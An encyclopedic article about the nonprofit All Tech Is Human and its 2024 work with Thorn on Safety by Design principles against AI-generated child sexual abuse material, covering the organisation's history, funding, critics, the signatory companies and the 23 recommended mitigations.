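# All Tech Is Human and the 2024 child safety principles for generative AI

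## All Tech Is Human since 2018: its founding, community, reports and job board

All Tech Is Human is a nonprofit organisation in New York that builds a community of people working on the social effects of technology and publishes guides, reports and a job board for them. David Ryan Polgar, a lawyer and educator by background, founded it in 2018. It calls the field responsible tech, an umbrella term for work in companies, government, universities and civil society to align technology with the public interest. *Responsible Technology Careers* (Tweed, 2022) gives the organisation's longer definition, which describes the aim as bringing digital technologies closer to "individual and societal values and expectations". One large branch of the field is trust and safety, in which people at technology companies work to prevent and respond to abuse of their services. In 2024 All Tech Is Human and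 Thorn, a US child protection nonprofit, published a set of principles for AI companies, which eleven companies have adopted. The principles concern child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor, and especially AIG-CSAM, which is CSAM made wholly or partly with generative AI. They are based on Safety by Design, which means building protections into a product from the start of its development instead of adding them after harm has occurred.

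### From a phrase to a funded organisation

In *The Story of All Tech Is Human*, Polgar dates his interest in how technology affects people to 2012, when he began to write and speak about it. Broadcasters tended to treat him as a gadget expert, and a man at one of his first talks asked for help with his computer. In 2015 he co-founded the Digital Citizenship Summit, which met the following year at Twitter's headquarters. In June 2017 he started Funny as Tech, a monthly show in which guests discussed tech ethics at a New York comedy theatre. He noticed that people on stage there dropped their talking points and spoke about how a subject made them feel. In *Challenging Silicon Valley's Tech Determinism*, an NYU profile of his work, he complains that academic settings encourage "ten-cent words" and so keep people away.

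Polgar coined the phrase "all tech is human" in a 2017 piece. In March 2018 he organised a panel on the misaligned interests of technology companies and the people on their platforms. A few days before the panel, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The day before the panel, one of the panellists, the CNN correspondent Laurie Segall, conducted the first interview with Mark Zuckerberg after the scandal. The interest encouraged Polgar to try a larger event. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, offered a space for 200 people. A LinkedIn post about the plan attracted the attention of Paula Goldman at Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder, and the firm became a supporter. The summit took place in October 2018 and sold out.

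Another small grant from Omidyar Network paid for four gatherings in 2019, two in New York and one each in San Francisco and Seattle. At all of them, people asked Polgar whether someone with their background belonged in this work and how they could find others doing it. In 2020 he pitched a guide to answer these questions. A prominent funder, whom he does not name, told him that nobody needed one. He made it anyway during the lockdown, with a volunteer working group, a standalone design tool he barely knew how to use and two days of continuous typing, and released the first *Responsible Tech Guide* that September. Polgar concludes that one should trust the needs of a community over the opinions of insulated people. His evidence is a single case, which he recounts himself, but other funders did soon disagree with the first. Michelle Shevin of the Ford Foundation signed on in June 2021, and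 the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds public-interest uses of AI and data, followed shortly after.

### Legal form, staff and money

All Tech Is Human describes itself as a nonprofit, but it is legally a project of a larger nonprofit. Its first fiscal sponsor was the Hopewell Fund, a charity that hosts new projects. Its current sponsor is the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a research body more than a century old. According to SSRC's *Fiscal Sponsorship*, a sponsored project uses the council's tax-exempt status, financial systems and grant management, and can accept gifts and grants that only a registered charity may receive. Charges for 2026 summit tickets appeared on card statements under the council's name.

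This makes the budget hard for outsiders to work out, since a sponsored project normally has no tax filing of its own. The most specific figure dates from late 2021, when All Tech Is Human announced over $650,000 in grants for 2022 and beyond from Ford, McGovern and the Susan Crown Exchange, a youth-focused foundation. The announcement also named Pivotal Ventures, Melinda French Gates's investment company, as a backer. By early 2023 the organization also listed Schmidt Futures and Unfinished among its funders. A year later it thanked the Siegel Family Endowment, the Oak Foundation and the Online Trust & Safety Fund, and described Ford's support as previous. Corporate funding has become more visible since then. Mastercard and Pinterest were the partners for the 2025 summit, and the sponsors in 2026 also included Microsoft, Google, GitHub and Workday.

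All Tech Is Human has a small staff. In July 2026 it listed Polgar as president, Sherine Kazim as executive director and Sandra Khalil as associate director, along with a group of fellows and advisers. Kazim spoke at the first summit in 2018. Rebekah Tweed, who created the job board, was executive director before Kazim.

### How the activities work

The community centres on a free group on Slack, the workplace chat service. People apply to join through a form, and Polgar reads the applications himself because, he says, he learns from them what people in the field are struggling with. The group has channels for particular cities and regions, for events and jobs, and for sharing members' projects and research.

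Published figures for the size of the Slack community differ mostly because they date from different years. It had over 2,000 members in late 2021 and over 4,000 in early 2023. In 2024 All Tech Is Human counted over 8,000 from 88 countries. By July 2026 *ATIH's Slack Community* listed over 14,000 in 115 countries, and publicity for that October's summit gave a figure of over 15,000 in 117. All Tech Is Human's home page still had an older count, "over 10K members across 100+ countries", in November 2026. Polgar's figure of over twelve thousand, from about 2025, is for applications he had read, so it includes anyone he turned away. When he speaks of a community of "tens of thousands", he must mean a wider group than the Slack members. None of these numbers measures activity, and people can easily keep a Slack account after they lose interest.

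Some of these people meet at summits and mixers. An online summit in 2021 drew 1,222 attendees from 60 countries. In 2022 the organisation held twelve in-person gatherings, and it has since run smaller events with consulates, universities and trade bodies. The annual summit in New York has become more selective as it has grown. All Tech Is Human's *Responsible Tech Summit Recap*, written after the 2025 event, describes plans for a "highly curated" next summit for 375 bridge-builders and decision-makers. People without a ticket can watch the livestream for free.

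All Tech Is Human's mentorship program began in 2021 and had served over 1,000 mentees by late 2024. *Building the Future of Responsible Tech* (Welsh, 2024) describes the 2024 round, in which 102 mentors led 319 mentees in groups that met six times over six months. About a third of the mentees wanted to move into responsible tech from another field, and 18.6% were actively looking for a new role in it. Most worked on an opinion article, a portfolio or a LinkedIn profile, but one developed a comic series on technology policy and another was starting a monthly discussion in Sri Lanka.

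The reports come out of working groups that the organisation recruits through an open call. A 2021 group on how digital spaces might better fit human experience had 150 people. More recent publications often begin with a workshop or a partner instead. IBM Research sponsored a 2024 workshop on AI governance for about 75 practitioners, and their discussions were summarised in a report. Mastercard co-authored All Tech Is Human's *Building Inter-party Trust in AI* (2026), a white paper on how companies that depend on each other's AI systems can check them. A 2024 report on encryption and child safety used the definition of Safety by Design from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. That definition puts users' safety and rights at the centre of how a product is designed and built.

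All Tech Is Human's flagship publication is still the *Responsible Tech Guide*, which now has a 2026 edition. The first version, published in partnership with New York University's Alliance for Public Interest Technology, was for students and young professionals who cared about the field but did not know its careers, organisations or courses of study. The guide is closer to a directory than a treatise. The 2022 edition has about 280 pages, including more than seventy of career interviews and over forty listing organisations.

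The job board lists vacancies in responsible AI, trust and safety, public interest technology and related fields. Anyone can submit a vacancy, and a newsletter sends new listings to subscribers. All Tech Is Human also offers paid matching. Previously, it introduced candidates to employers and took a fee only if the employer hired one. In early 2023 its pool held over 700 people. It now works with Highspring, a staffing and consulting firm that draws up shortlists from a pool that All Tech Is Human says numbers in the thousands. The partners also plan to publish data on salaries and the skills employers ask for.

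### The 2025 Responsible AI Impact Report and the 2026 summit

All Tech Is Human's *Responsible AI Impact Report*, with Tweed as lead author, was the organisation's first report of its kind. It surveys what civil society groups have contributed to the governance and testing of AI. Tweed and her colleagues find that the field is moving from principles to practice and from voluntary guidelines to enforceable standards. They also see the beginnings of "Public AI", meaning shared systems and infrastructure built for collective benefit, as an alternative to AI that private companies control. They warn that the most advanced models, and agents that act on a user's behalf, amplify existing dangers and show that current safeguards are inadequate. Their examples include fraud, biased face recognition, the psychological effects of AI companions and help with biological weapons.

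The report presents AI assurance, the work of producing evidence that a system does what its maker promises, as much of the remedy. This requires common standards, documentation throughout a system's life, independent audits, and red teaming (testing a system for ways it can be made to cause harm) by people from many countries and backgrounds. For 2026, the report recommends stronger regulation grounded in rights, at a time of pressure to deregulate, and assurance work that yields evidence an auditor can use. It also recommends helping nonprofits and public agencies that lack the capacity for this work, protecting the integrity of information, providing guidance on AI companions, and building more shared public infrastructure. In survey results contributed by Kevin Barenblat of Fast Forward, which supports technology nonprofits, 71% of responding nonprofits that use AI had processes for assessing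 its risks, while 41% named a lack of in-house expertise as a barrier.

The word "impact" in the title needs some care. The report surveys other people's work, but it was written by people who belong to the field, and the groups it cites include All Tech Is Human itself and the McGovern Foundation, which paid for the report. Readers can learn from it what civil society has been doing and what it wants, but not necessarily how much difference that work made to the companies.

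The 2026 summit also addressed the shift from principles to enforcement. All Tech Is Human's *Responsible Tech Summit 2026* (2026) gave the theme as embedding accountability in the AI era, and the event filled the Times Center in Manhattan on 29 October. According to All Tech Is Human (2026), the data scientist Cathy O'Neil said that nobody can truly audit the most advanced models, because each benchmark fixes one problem while others appear. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said industry lobbying had made him drop an auditing requirement from the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. On a panel about Safety by Design, Thorn's chief executive Julie Cordua said the past decade would have gone better if product managers had been responsible for safety metrics, instead of a separate team that saw products just before launch. Also in 2026, the organisation put four courses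 on responsible AI on LinkedIn Learning and planned a gathering with the Finnish consulate on quantum computing and AI.

### Polgar's argument

The organisation's name reflects Polgar's view that a technology is the sum of the decisions of the people who design, develop and deploy it, so somebody is responsible for it and could have decided otherwise. He objects to the way many leading voices talk about AI as if it were evolving on its own, because he thinks this conveniently lets those responsible escape blame. He also argues that a small part of society makes decisions that affect billions, and that these people tend to lack the range of ideas found among people without power. The ten principles of All Tech Is Human therefore call for a "grassroots-power model", a network that connects the two groups.

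People make technology, but whether they can steer it is a harder question. Rival companies may each freely choose to hurry and together produce a result that none of them wanted, and a sensible determinist needs to claim little more than that. Polgar gave a partial answer in his opening remarks at the 2026 summit, where he said that the bigger crisis is our difficulty in working together across sectors. If he is right, it is reasonable to build an organization that brings the sectors together. He also said that AI is not going to wipe us out in the next ten years, so the job is to deal with harms already here. He was surer of this than the evidence allows, and Bores, on the same stage that day, refused to choose between near-term and catastrophic risks.

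The case for the organisation's particular role also rests on Polgar's claim that society is stuck at the last of three steps in solving a problem: seeing that it exists, understanding its causes, and building solutions. He argues that campaigners do the first and researchers the second. In *How to Tackle Thorny Tech & Society Issues*, he asks why there is so little progress if so many people agree that there are major problems with technology.

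Two other answers came up at his own summit. Bores already had a solution, a drafted legal requirement, but lost it to companies that did not want it. He lacked power, and more conversation between the sectors would not obviously have given him any. O'Neil's complaint belongs to the second step, because if nobody knows how to audit a frontier model, the research is not finished. A convener is valuable when people who each know part of the answer have never met. Some problems are surely like that, but it seems unlikely that most are.

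### What the community has changed, and what critics say

The evidence is strongest on careers, but still thin. All Tech Is Human's *Responsible Tech Careers & Job Board* says that hundreds of community members have found roles through the board, and Welsh writes that many former mentees have built careers in the field. Neither gives a precise count or says how many people tried. There is also no comparison with similar people who had no mentor, and vacancies on a public board are usually open to people who never saw the board. For the *2024 Ecosystem Pulse Report*, Watson (2024) spent a year studying the community's makeup and motivations rather than the effects of membership. The organisation has also analysed over 5,700 job postings for a study of the responsible tech workforce, which should show what employers want but not who got jobs because of All Tech Is Human.

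All Tech Is Human can point to more policy activities than policy results. Its *The People's AI Action Plan, AI Assurance, and Information Integrity* lists guidance on elections from a project with the United Nations Development Programme and a workshop in London with the trade body techUK, but no law or rule that changed as a result of either. The organisation's influence on how people describe their own work is easier to see. Vota (2025) wrote in *Why Every ICT4D Practitioner Should Care About Responsible Technology* that the 2025 guide had given a name and a framework to what people who use digital technology in international development were already doing. Vota added that the field is splitting up over competing priorities, geography and scarce resources, which is a problem for an organisation that aims to hold it together.

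Lucas Ropek, a technology journalist quoted by Willison (2023), wrote that the industry's embrace of "ethics" and "safety" is partly about reassuring the public, and that there is no reason to expect such efforts to make a difference once they conflict with a company's financial interests. Ropek was not writing about All Tech Is Human, but his objection is relevant to it because the organisation trains and places people for ethics and safety jobs, earns money when employers hire, and has Microsoft and Google among its summit sponsors. If Ropek is right, a larger and more diverse responsible tech workforce would help companies reassure the public without changing their decisions.

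The organisation replies that change comes from the inside and needs everyone to take part. In its fifth principle, it calls for an "agnostic space" where people who distrust each other can compare values and trade-offs, and All Tech Is Human (2025) describes its role as a "trusted, neutral convener". Its programme gives this some support. O'Neil and the investigative journalist Julia Angwin both spoke at a summit partly funded by technology companies, and Tweed has hosted a livestream with Karen Hao on *Empire of AI*, her very critical book about OpenAI. The organisation also calls for stronger regulation in its Impact Report, which an industry mouthpiece would be unlikely to do. Company money has therefore not kept critics out. It is much harder to establish whether those critics have changed anything that a sponsor makes or sells, and talks and guides are not enough to show this. The work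 with Thorn offers a better test, because the companies signed up to specific commitments about their products.

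## From working group to signed commitments, July 2023 to July 2024

Thorn, All Tech Is Human's partner on the principles, has built technology against child sexual abuse since 2012. Its tools help companies detect and report CSAM and help investigators find victims. Rebecca Portnoff, its vice president of data science at the time, had worked on AI and child safety for over a decade. In June 2023 she and a Thorn colleague, Melissa Stroebel, published an early paper on generative AI and CSAM with David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online services. Thorn's working group with All Tech Is Human began the next month.

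### What the organisers knew at the time

The group's paper, *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), describes four kinds of harm. Realistic synthetic images make victims harder to identify because they add to the huge amount of material that investigators already search for children who are in danger now. Generative AI also creates new victims when people sexualise ordinary photographs of children, and it harms past victims again when offenders make new images of them. Some of the people doing this are children bullying their classmates. Thorn and its co-authors also expected AIG-CSAM to increase demand for abuse material, and warned that AI models could give offenders advice on committing abuse and hiding it.

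The evidence for growing demand was the weakest. The paper cites an academic analysis of print media coverage of offenders and a letter in which state attorneys general called for a study of the problem. Neither could show that synthetic images create demand. On its website, Thorn (2024) instead made the more cautious claim that AI lowers the social and technical barriers to sexualising minors and may encourage the belief that such images are harmless.

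Companies report suspected CSAM to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). These reports contained over 88 million files of CSAM and related material in 2022 and over 100 million in 2023. Thorn and its co-authors described the prevalence of AI-generated CSAM as small but growing, so they worried mainly that it would add to the strain on an already burdened system. According to Project Liberty's 2024 newsletter *Lip service or tipping point*, a Stanford report from spring 2024 found that NCMEC's reporting system was overwhelmed and unprepared for AI-generated material. Project Liberty's alliance includes both Thorn and All Tech Is Human.

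In December 2023 Thiel published a report that found CSAM in a public dataset developers had used to train AI models. A developer could therefore have trained a model on images of real abuse without knowing it. The report gave the working group a concrete argument for checking training data, though it came five months after the group started and so cannot have prompted the effort. Project Liberty also cited research showing that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or stop its distribution, when no central authority controls it.

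These concerns date from 2023 and early 2024, when offenders were using AI mainly for images and text. In April 2024 Portnoff said that abuse with AI video was "just around the corner". By July she described it as nascent but already occurring.

### From the first meetings to the announcement

The group's members came from generative AI companies and were asked to agree on measures against misuse, then endorse them. Portnoff wanted the group to include developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, as well as companies that keep their models on their own servers. She thought both had opportunities to protect children and a responsibility to act on them.

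Thorn's *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, a comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows the work before it was finished. The comment is undated, but it cites Thiel's December 2023 report and describes the companies' commitments as "currently being secured", which places it between December 2023 and April 2024. The paper was nearly complete by then. The comment sets out 13 of the paper's recommended measures, and the final version has 23. Each page of the comment is marked not for distribution, although NIST published it on its website.

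Companies then had to get the commitments approved internally. At an online panel, recorded in Thorn's *A Safety by Design conversation* (2024), Ella Irwin of Stability AI, which develops image models, said agreement within her company had not been hard. Chelsea Carlson of OpenAI said technical experts had to work out which measures were possible, which were merely difficult, and what could replace the rest. Portnoff said that in the past, companies had repeatedly told her that the subject was too horrific to look at, or that there was no point in trying without a perfect solution.

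Google had the most elaborate process. Emily Cashman Kirstein, who leads its policy work on child safety and used to work at Thorn, described it in Thorn's *TrustCon 2024 Panel* (2024), a recorded discussion at a trust and safety conference. She and her colleagues sought consensus in one product area after another, then presented the principles to several leadership forums as an extension of Google's existing AI principles. She found that she also had to persuade teams she had never considered.

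Thorn and All Tech Is Human announced the commitments on April 23, 2024. Thorn (2024) named nine companies in its press release but left out Amazon. All Tech Is Human included Amazon the same day, and Thorn added it later.

### What each partner did

Thorn led the technical work. Polgar (2024), in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*, wrote that Portnoff headed the working group and that he took part himself. Four of the paper's fourteen named authors came from Thorn. Thorn also holds the copyright and offered companies its own reference data for checking models. It later surveyed the companies on their progress, and Portnoff wrote up the first answers.

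All Tech Is Human co-organised the initiative and co-authored the paper, which lists Polgar, Rebekah Tweed and Professor Renée Cummings as the organisation's three authors. It had already hosted a discussion of Safety by Design in 2023 with Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner. Portnoff said it had been an easy decision to ask the organisation to lead the initiative with Thorn, partly because it understood how fast technology develops. Kirstein credited both nonprofits with bringing the industry together for long and difficult conversations.

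These are compliments between partners at public events, and they are incomplete. Neither nonprofit said in its announcement which companies All Tech Is Human recruited, what its three authors drafted or who paid for their time. Most likely, All Tech Is Human mattered mainly as a convener, and Thorn and the companies supplied the expertise on CSAM and machine learning.

### Who wrote the paper and who signed

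It is easy to confuse the companies that helped write the paper with those that committed to the principles. Only four did both.

| | Co-wrote the paper | Did not co-write it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in April 2024 | Amazon (through AWS AI), Civitai, Metaphysic, Stability AI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Signed in July 2024 | None | Invoke |
| Pledged to support clients | Teleperformance | None |
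| Not on the list of signatories | Hugging Face, Inflection | None |

Thorn's press release counts Anthropic among the paper's writers, but the paper acknowledges Anthropic only as a reviewer, alongside Thiel and others. Google staff took part in the working group but are not among the paper's authors.

Several of the smaller signatories have unusual roles. Civitai hosts models built by other people, Metaphysic makes AI video for film studios, and Invoke provides studios with software for generating images. Teleperformance, now called TP, is an outsourcing company that moderates content. In *Championing Child Safety in the Digital Age* (2024), TP promised to help its clients "wherever possible" with tasks such as reviewing training data and detecting abuse.

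The most striking absence is Hugging Face, a leading host of open models and datasets, because one of the nine principles is about hosting models responsibly. The developers xAI, Apple and Midjourney are also missing, as are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Polgar wrote in April that more companies would join over the coming weeks. Invoke joined twelve weeks later, and there is no sign that any other company followed. Portnoff and Simpson (2025) listed the same eleven signatories in *Safety by Design* in October 2025. Anthropic still describes itself as a signatory in its *Child safety guidance for developers*. In May 2026, McDowell (2026) wrote in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that the approach of Runway, an image and video company, "closely aligns" with the principles, but he did not say that Runway had signed them.

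### What the companies promised

Signatories made a voluntary public pledge to publish progress reports and follow the nine principles, three each for developing, deploying and maintaining AI models. Some companies also committed to particular mitigations, the paper's term for its 23 more specific measures. The published terms gave Thorn and All Tech Is Human no power to inspect or penalise companies. The paper mentions outside audits only under "further opportunities", as something companies could do.

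The two nonprofits recommended that every company report quarterly. Only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke agreed, according to *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024). The other eight, which include all the largest signatories, chose to report once a year. Thorn has since moved all the companies to annual reports (Thorn, 2025).

The companies also worded their commitments differently. Microsoft (2024) reproduced all nine principles in full and promised to share progress "regularly". Meta reproduced them too, but added that they were "to be applied as appropriate". In a note, it also limited the principle on removing harmful models and services to search engines and public-facing hosts of other developers' models. That limit may fairly reflect where the principle is relevant, but "as appropriate" is harder to defend because Meta did not say who would decide what was appropriate.

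OpenAI (2024) published a shortened list of eight items that omitted responsible hosting. It also replaced the principle on content provenance, or ways to show that AI made an image, with a promise to "deploy solutions to address adversarial misuse". OpenAI linked to the full text and endorsed the principles as a whole, so the differences may only be careless summarising, but a reader who relied on OpenAI's page would see a weaker pledge.

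Two companies gave more detail. Anthropic listed seventeen mitigations it was "working towards". Invoke (2024) listed eleven it would carry out and nine it had already adopted, and briefly explained what each meant for its products. This makes Invoke's pledge the easiest to check, though the company was among the smallest involved.

Even the shared text leaves room for interpretation. It commits companies to "considering" watermarks or similar signals "as technically feasible", and to "endeavor" to provide information about their models. A company could therefore keep some parts of the pledge without producing anything visible to outsiders.

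### The argument over a voluntary pledge

Matt Soeth, then All Tech Is Human's head of trust and safety, argued that the principles would help safety teams that companies consult too late, because a common standard lets those teams show engineers what other companies have agreed to do. Kirstein's experience partly supports him. She said the approval process had brought Google's child safety teams more attention from leadership, and that the company now had an external commitment to answer for.

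Writing the standard with industry also had practical advantages. Companies know what their systems can do, and some safety work involves legal problems that outsiders might overlook. For instance, testing whether a model can produce AIG-CSAM may be illegal. Companies can also reach an agreement faster than legislators can pass a law, although this agreement took nine months.

However, a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. Theodora Skeadas, who represented All Tech Is Human at the conference in July 2024, had worked on Twitter's transparency reports. She pointed out that Twitter had ended several voluntary programmes, including one that shared data on state-backed influence campaigns with researchers. Portnoff accepted that some companies would not sign the pledge and others would move too slowly. Those that don't sign are a particular problem because the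 companies that most need to change are probably not the ones most willing to sign.

It is also unclear how much signing required of companies that had already done a lot on child safety. Kirstein said that Google's safety requirements were in place before it signed, and *An update on our child safety efforts and commitments* (Jasper, 2024) described the principles as complementing the company's existing work. Kirstein also praised the principles for not being specific, since this left room for innovation. She is right that detailed rules for AI go out of date quickly, but signing a principle changes little if it is loose enough to fit whatever a company already does.

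Some of the people and organisations involved had overlapping interests. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an established funder of All Tech Is Human, also supported Thorn's leading role in the working group. Thorn disclosed this in the announcement. The foundation had no obvious reason to want lenient terms, but two nonprofits with a common funder are not fully independent checks on each other. Polgar has also sat on Teleperformance's Trust & Safety Advisory Council, according to Tech Policy Press' *David Ryan Polgar*. The paper's author list gives only his role at All Tech Is Human.

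Teleperformance sells content moderation, and companies that follow the paper's recommendations may need more of it. Thorn has a similar interest because it offers companies consulting and a detection product called Safer. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), published on Safer's website, promotes the approach. Both interests favour more safeguards. The greater risk of leniency came from the companies that would have to carry out the measures, four of which helped write them. They had the most influence over the terms that burdened them, and the pledge is weakest on those terms, especially the frequency of reports and the lack of audits.

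Thorn did not consider voluntary commitments sufficient. It planned to use the progress reports to apply public pressure, work with standards bodies to make outside audits possible, and advise lawmakers on what was technically feasible. Eighteen months after the announcement, Thorn wrote in *Safety by Design* (2025) that changing individual companies was "not enough" and that standards and policy make child safety "a requirement, not just a choice".

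## What the 2024 principles ask AI companies to do

The nine principles apply at three stages, when a company develops an AI model, deploys it (makes it available for use) and maintains it as offenders look for new ways to misuse it. They cover AIG-CSAM and child sexual exploitation material (CSEM), a shorthand for wider content such as grooming text, sexual extortion text and requests for CSAM. The table condenses the wording that Thorn published for the signatories.

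| Stage | Principle | What it asks of a company |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Source training data responsibly | Avoid risky sources, remove and report abuse material, and address the risk of mixing depictions of children with adult sexual content |
| Develop | Stress-test models | Test regularly, within the law, for the ability to produce abusive content, and use the results to improve the model |
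| Develop | Employ content provenance | Develop reliable ways to show that AI made an image or video |
| Deploy | Safeguard products and services | Combat abusive content and conduct, and let users report it |
| Deploy | Host models responsibly | Assess the company's own models before release, and minimise hosting of other people's models that generate AIG-CSAM |
| Deploy | Encourage developer ownership | Publish information about models, including steps taken for child safety |
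| Maintain | Avoid spreading harmful tools | Remove models and services built for abuse from platforms and search results |
| Maintain | Invest in research | Study new forms of misuse and keep safeguards up to date |
| Maintain | Fight abuse on platforms | Detect and remove CSAM, AIG-CSAM and CSEM |

These are aims. The 23 mitigations in the 2024 paper turn them into tasks for particular teams.

### Grades for the 23 mitigations

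Seven of the mitigations belong to development, seven to deployment and nine to maintenance. Thorn and its co-authors estimate that 16 would have a "significant" impact, meaning game-changing, and seven an "incremental" one, meaning a positive step. They also grade scope, from narrow measures that a company can carry out alone to wide ones that may need several organisations to cooperate. Twelve measures are narrow, six are medium, three are wide and two span more than one grade. Each stage's list begins with measures that are both significant and narrow, so a company can start with the most important steps it can take alone.

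The three wide measures are marking AI-made images, assessing models before hosting them, and developing tools that protect ordinary photographs from AI manipulation. All three are rated "significant". Individual pledges suit these measures poorly because a company acting in good faith may still depend on others. The ratings are estimates that aren't based on measurements, so they are more useful for deciding what to do first than for predicting results.

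The paper also specifies which of five kinds of organisation each measure applies to: AI developers, AI providers (which host models), data hosting platforms, social platforms and search engines. Fourteen measures apply to both open and closed models. Three apply only to closed models: checking a model's inputs and outputs, showing warnings, and enforcing rules against users. Another three, on training data and model hosting, apply only to open models. The remaining three are for search engines or social platforms, whatever models they use.

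### Cleaning the training data

When choosing sources of training data, a developer should know where the data comes from and exclude websites and collections that experts have identified as likely to contain CSAM or CSEM. If it is unclear whether a new dataset has been audited, the developer should scan it before training. One method is hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abusive files. It makes few mistakes but finds only material that someone has already identified. The developer can also use a classifier, a model trained to estimate whether a file is abusive, which can catch new material but makes more errors.

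The developer then excludes whatever it finds, reports it where applicable and tells the dataset's curators. US federal law requires companies that provide electronic communications or remote computing services to report and preserve such material. A developer that provides neither may have no such duty, so Thorn and its co-authors advise it to consult lawyers and write its own policy. They also want the checks to cover every language in the data. Although they often ask only for best efforts elsewhere, they write that companies should not offer a service in a language in which they cannot protect users.

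Some models can combine concepts they learned separately, an ability researchers call compositional generalization. For example, a model trained on pictures of cats and pictures of hats may be able to draw a cat in a hat, even if no training picture showed one. Likewise, a model trained on adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children may be able to produce AIG-CSAM, even if every abusive file was removed from its training data. The paper therefore asks developers of open models to make best efforts to keep the two kinds of material out of the same training data. It also asks developers of software that makes people look younger on screen to leave out adult sexual content altogether.

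The draft Thorn sent to NIST was stricter. It gave the same instruction to developers of closed models and aimed at "eliminating the possibility" that anyone could combine the two. The change is defensible if a closed model's owner checks every request and output, but it makes the owner more dependent on those checks.

Separation may also work less well than its "significant" rating implies. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reported preliminary results from Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and her colleagues. They automatically filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children, and the model could still produce a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. Complete removal might still work, but an automatic filter is unlikely to achieve it on a dataset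 of billions of images.

### Protecting a running service

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can monitor how people use it. The paper asks such companies to check users' requests for attempts to produce abusive material, check uploaded files for CSAM, and check the model's output before it spreads. Where users type requests, the company should also show warnings to people who seek CSAM. Thorn and its co-authors rate these warnings as incremental and admit that the methods for triggering them may be imperfect.

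A first-party provider, which hosts only its own models, should let users report abusive output. A third-party provider, which hosts models built by others, should let users report the models themselves. Both should accept reports inside the product and in real time, and respond with links to support services. They should also release new models in phases, starting with small groups, so that they can find problems while few people have access.

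Enforcement usually means warning or banning the user. The paper extends it to the model. If a request has led to abusive output, the company can add a rule to its safety filter that blocks that request and variants of it. The rule stops other people from using the request, even if the company never identifies the first person who did.

When a company reports AI-generated material to NCMEC, it should use the label that NCMEC's reporting system provides for such files. This is among the easiest of the 23 measures to carry out, and the paper rates it as significant because analysts depend on the label to handle reports. The label gives analysts a reason to ask whether the scene shown took place. It does not mean that no child was harmed, since offenders also make AI images of real children.

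### How provenance works

A company can put provenance information in metadata, a record attached to the file, or in a watermark, a usually invisible signal in the image itself. Metadata that follows C2PA, an industry standard, can include the prompt that produced an image and any pictures the user supplied. A watermark detector typically reports little more than whether a watermark is present.

Metadata is more informative than a watermark but easily lost, because it is stored alongside the picture in the file and can disappear without changing the picture. A watermark has to survive ordinary edits such as resizing as well as deliberate tampering. Neither is secure alone, and Thorn and its co-authors recommend combining them. They also want hotlines and police to have any tool needed to read the marks. For open models, they recommend building the watermark into the process that generates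 the image, so it is harder to separate from the model.

An image with a valid provenance mark probably came from the AI model identified in the mark, but an unmarked image could be either a photograph or the output of a model whose developer never added marks. The developers who care least about child safety are the least likely to add them. Investigators looking for a child in danger will therefore still have to examine most unmarked material.

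### Deciding whether to host a model

The hosting rules are the most concrete part of the paper. When a third-party provider receives a new image model, it can first compare the file's fingerprint with a list of models known to be able to produce AIG-CSAM. Thorn keeps such a list but warns that it is incomplete.

If there is no match, the provider should assess the model directly. A model that cannot produce AIG-CSAM belongs to Category 1, and the provider can host it. A Category 2a model can produce it when someone explicitly asks, and a Category 2b model does so without being asked. The provider should hold back either kind until it has been fixed by retraining or direct editing. If no fix is practical, the provider can restrict the model to hosted generation, meaning that people can use it on the provider's site, where the provider filters requests, but cannot download it. The provider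 should refuse outright any Category 2c model, which is one optimised to produce AIG-CSAM.

The same rules apply to models that a provider accepted before it had an assessment process. The provider should take models in Categories 2a and 2b offline until they are fixed, and permanently remove those in Category 2c.

Many capable image models probably belong to Category 2a because of compositional generalization. A host that applied the rule strictly would have to withhold downloads of some of its most popular models. A host also cannot be sure that a model belongs to Category 1. Thorn's test data can help to show that a model can produce AIG-CSAM, but Thorn warns that a model that passes the test may still be able to produce it. The categories cover only images and video, so companies that host text models have no equivalent scale.

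Some hosts receive far too many models to test each one. In a 2025 presentation, Thorn listed the lack of scalable methods and of standard test data among the main obstacles. The paper suggests that hosts that can't test every model instead use a child safety section in the model card, the short document that describes a model. In this section, the developer states whether the training data contained abusive material, how they checked, whether an open model's data mixed adults and children, and what safety filters and tests the model has had. The host uses the answers to judge whether the model is likely to be in Category 2a or 2b.

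This is much weaker than a test, because a careless developer may not know the answers and a dishonest one can lie. The paper's ratings reflect the difference, with assessment before hosting rated significant and the child safety section rated incremental. The form is still worth requiring because it makes developers consider the question before release and gives a host grounds to act if an answer proves false.

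### Testing without breaking the law

Testing directly whether a model can produce AIG-CSAM is legally risky, because producing it can be a crime even in a safety test. Thorn and its co-authors tell companies to consult lawyers and suggest two ways to reduce the risk. Testers can check separately whether a model produces adult sexual content and whether it produces realistic depictions of children. If it does both readily and is good at combining concepts, it may well be able to produce AIG-CSAM. Testers can also connect the model's output directly to a classifier, which returns a score without displaying an image.

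Testers can only infer from the separate checks what a model can produce, and the paper acknowledges that researchers do not yet know when and how models combine concepts. The classifier comes closer to a direct test, but its accuracy depends on its training, and lawyers would still have to decide whether an image that nobody sees has been made. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming if the legal position were clearer. Thorn's engineers also have to wait for feedback from partners who are authorised to view CSAM.

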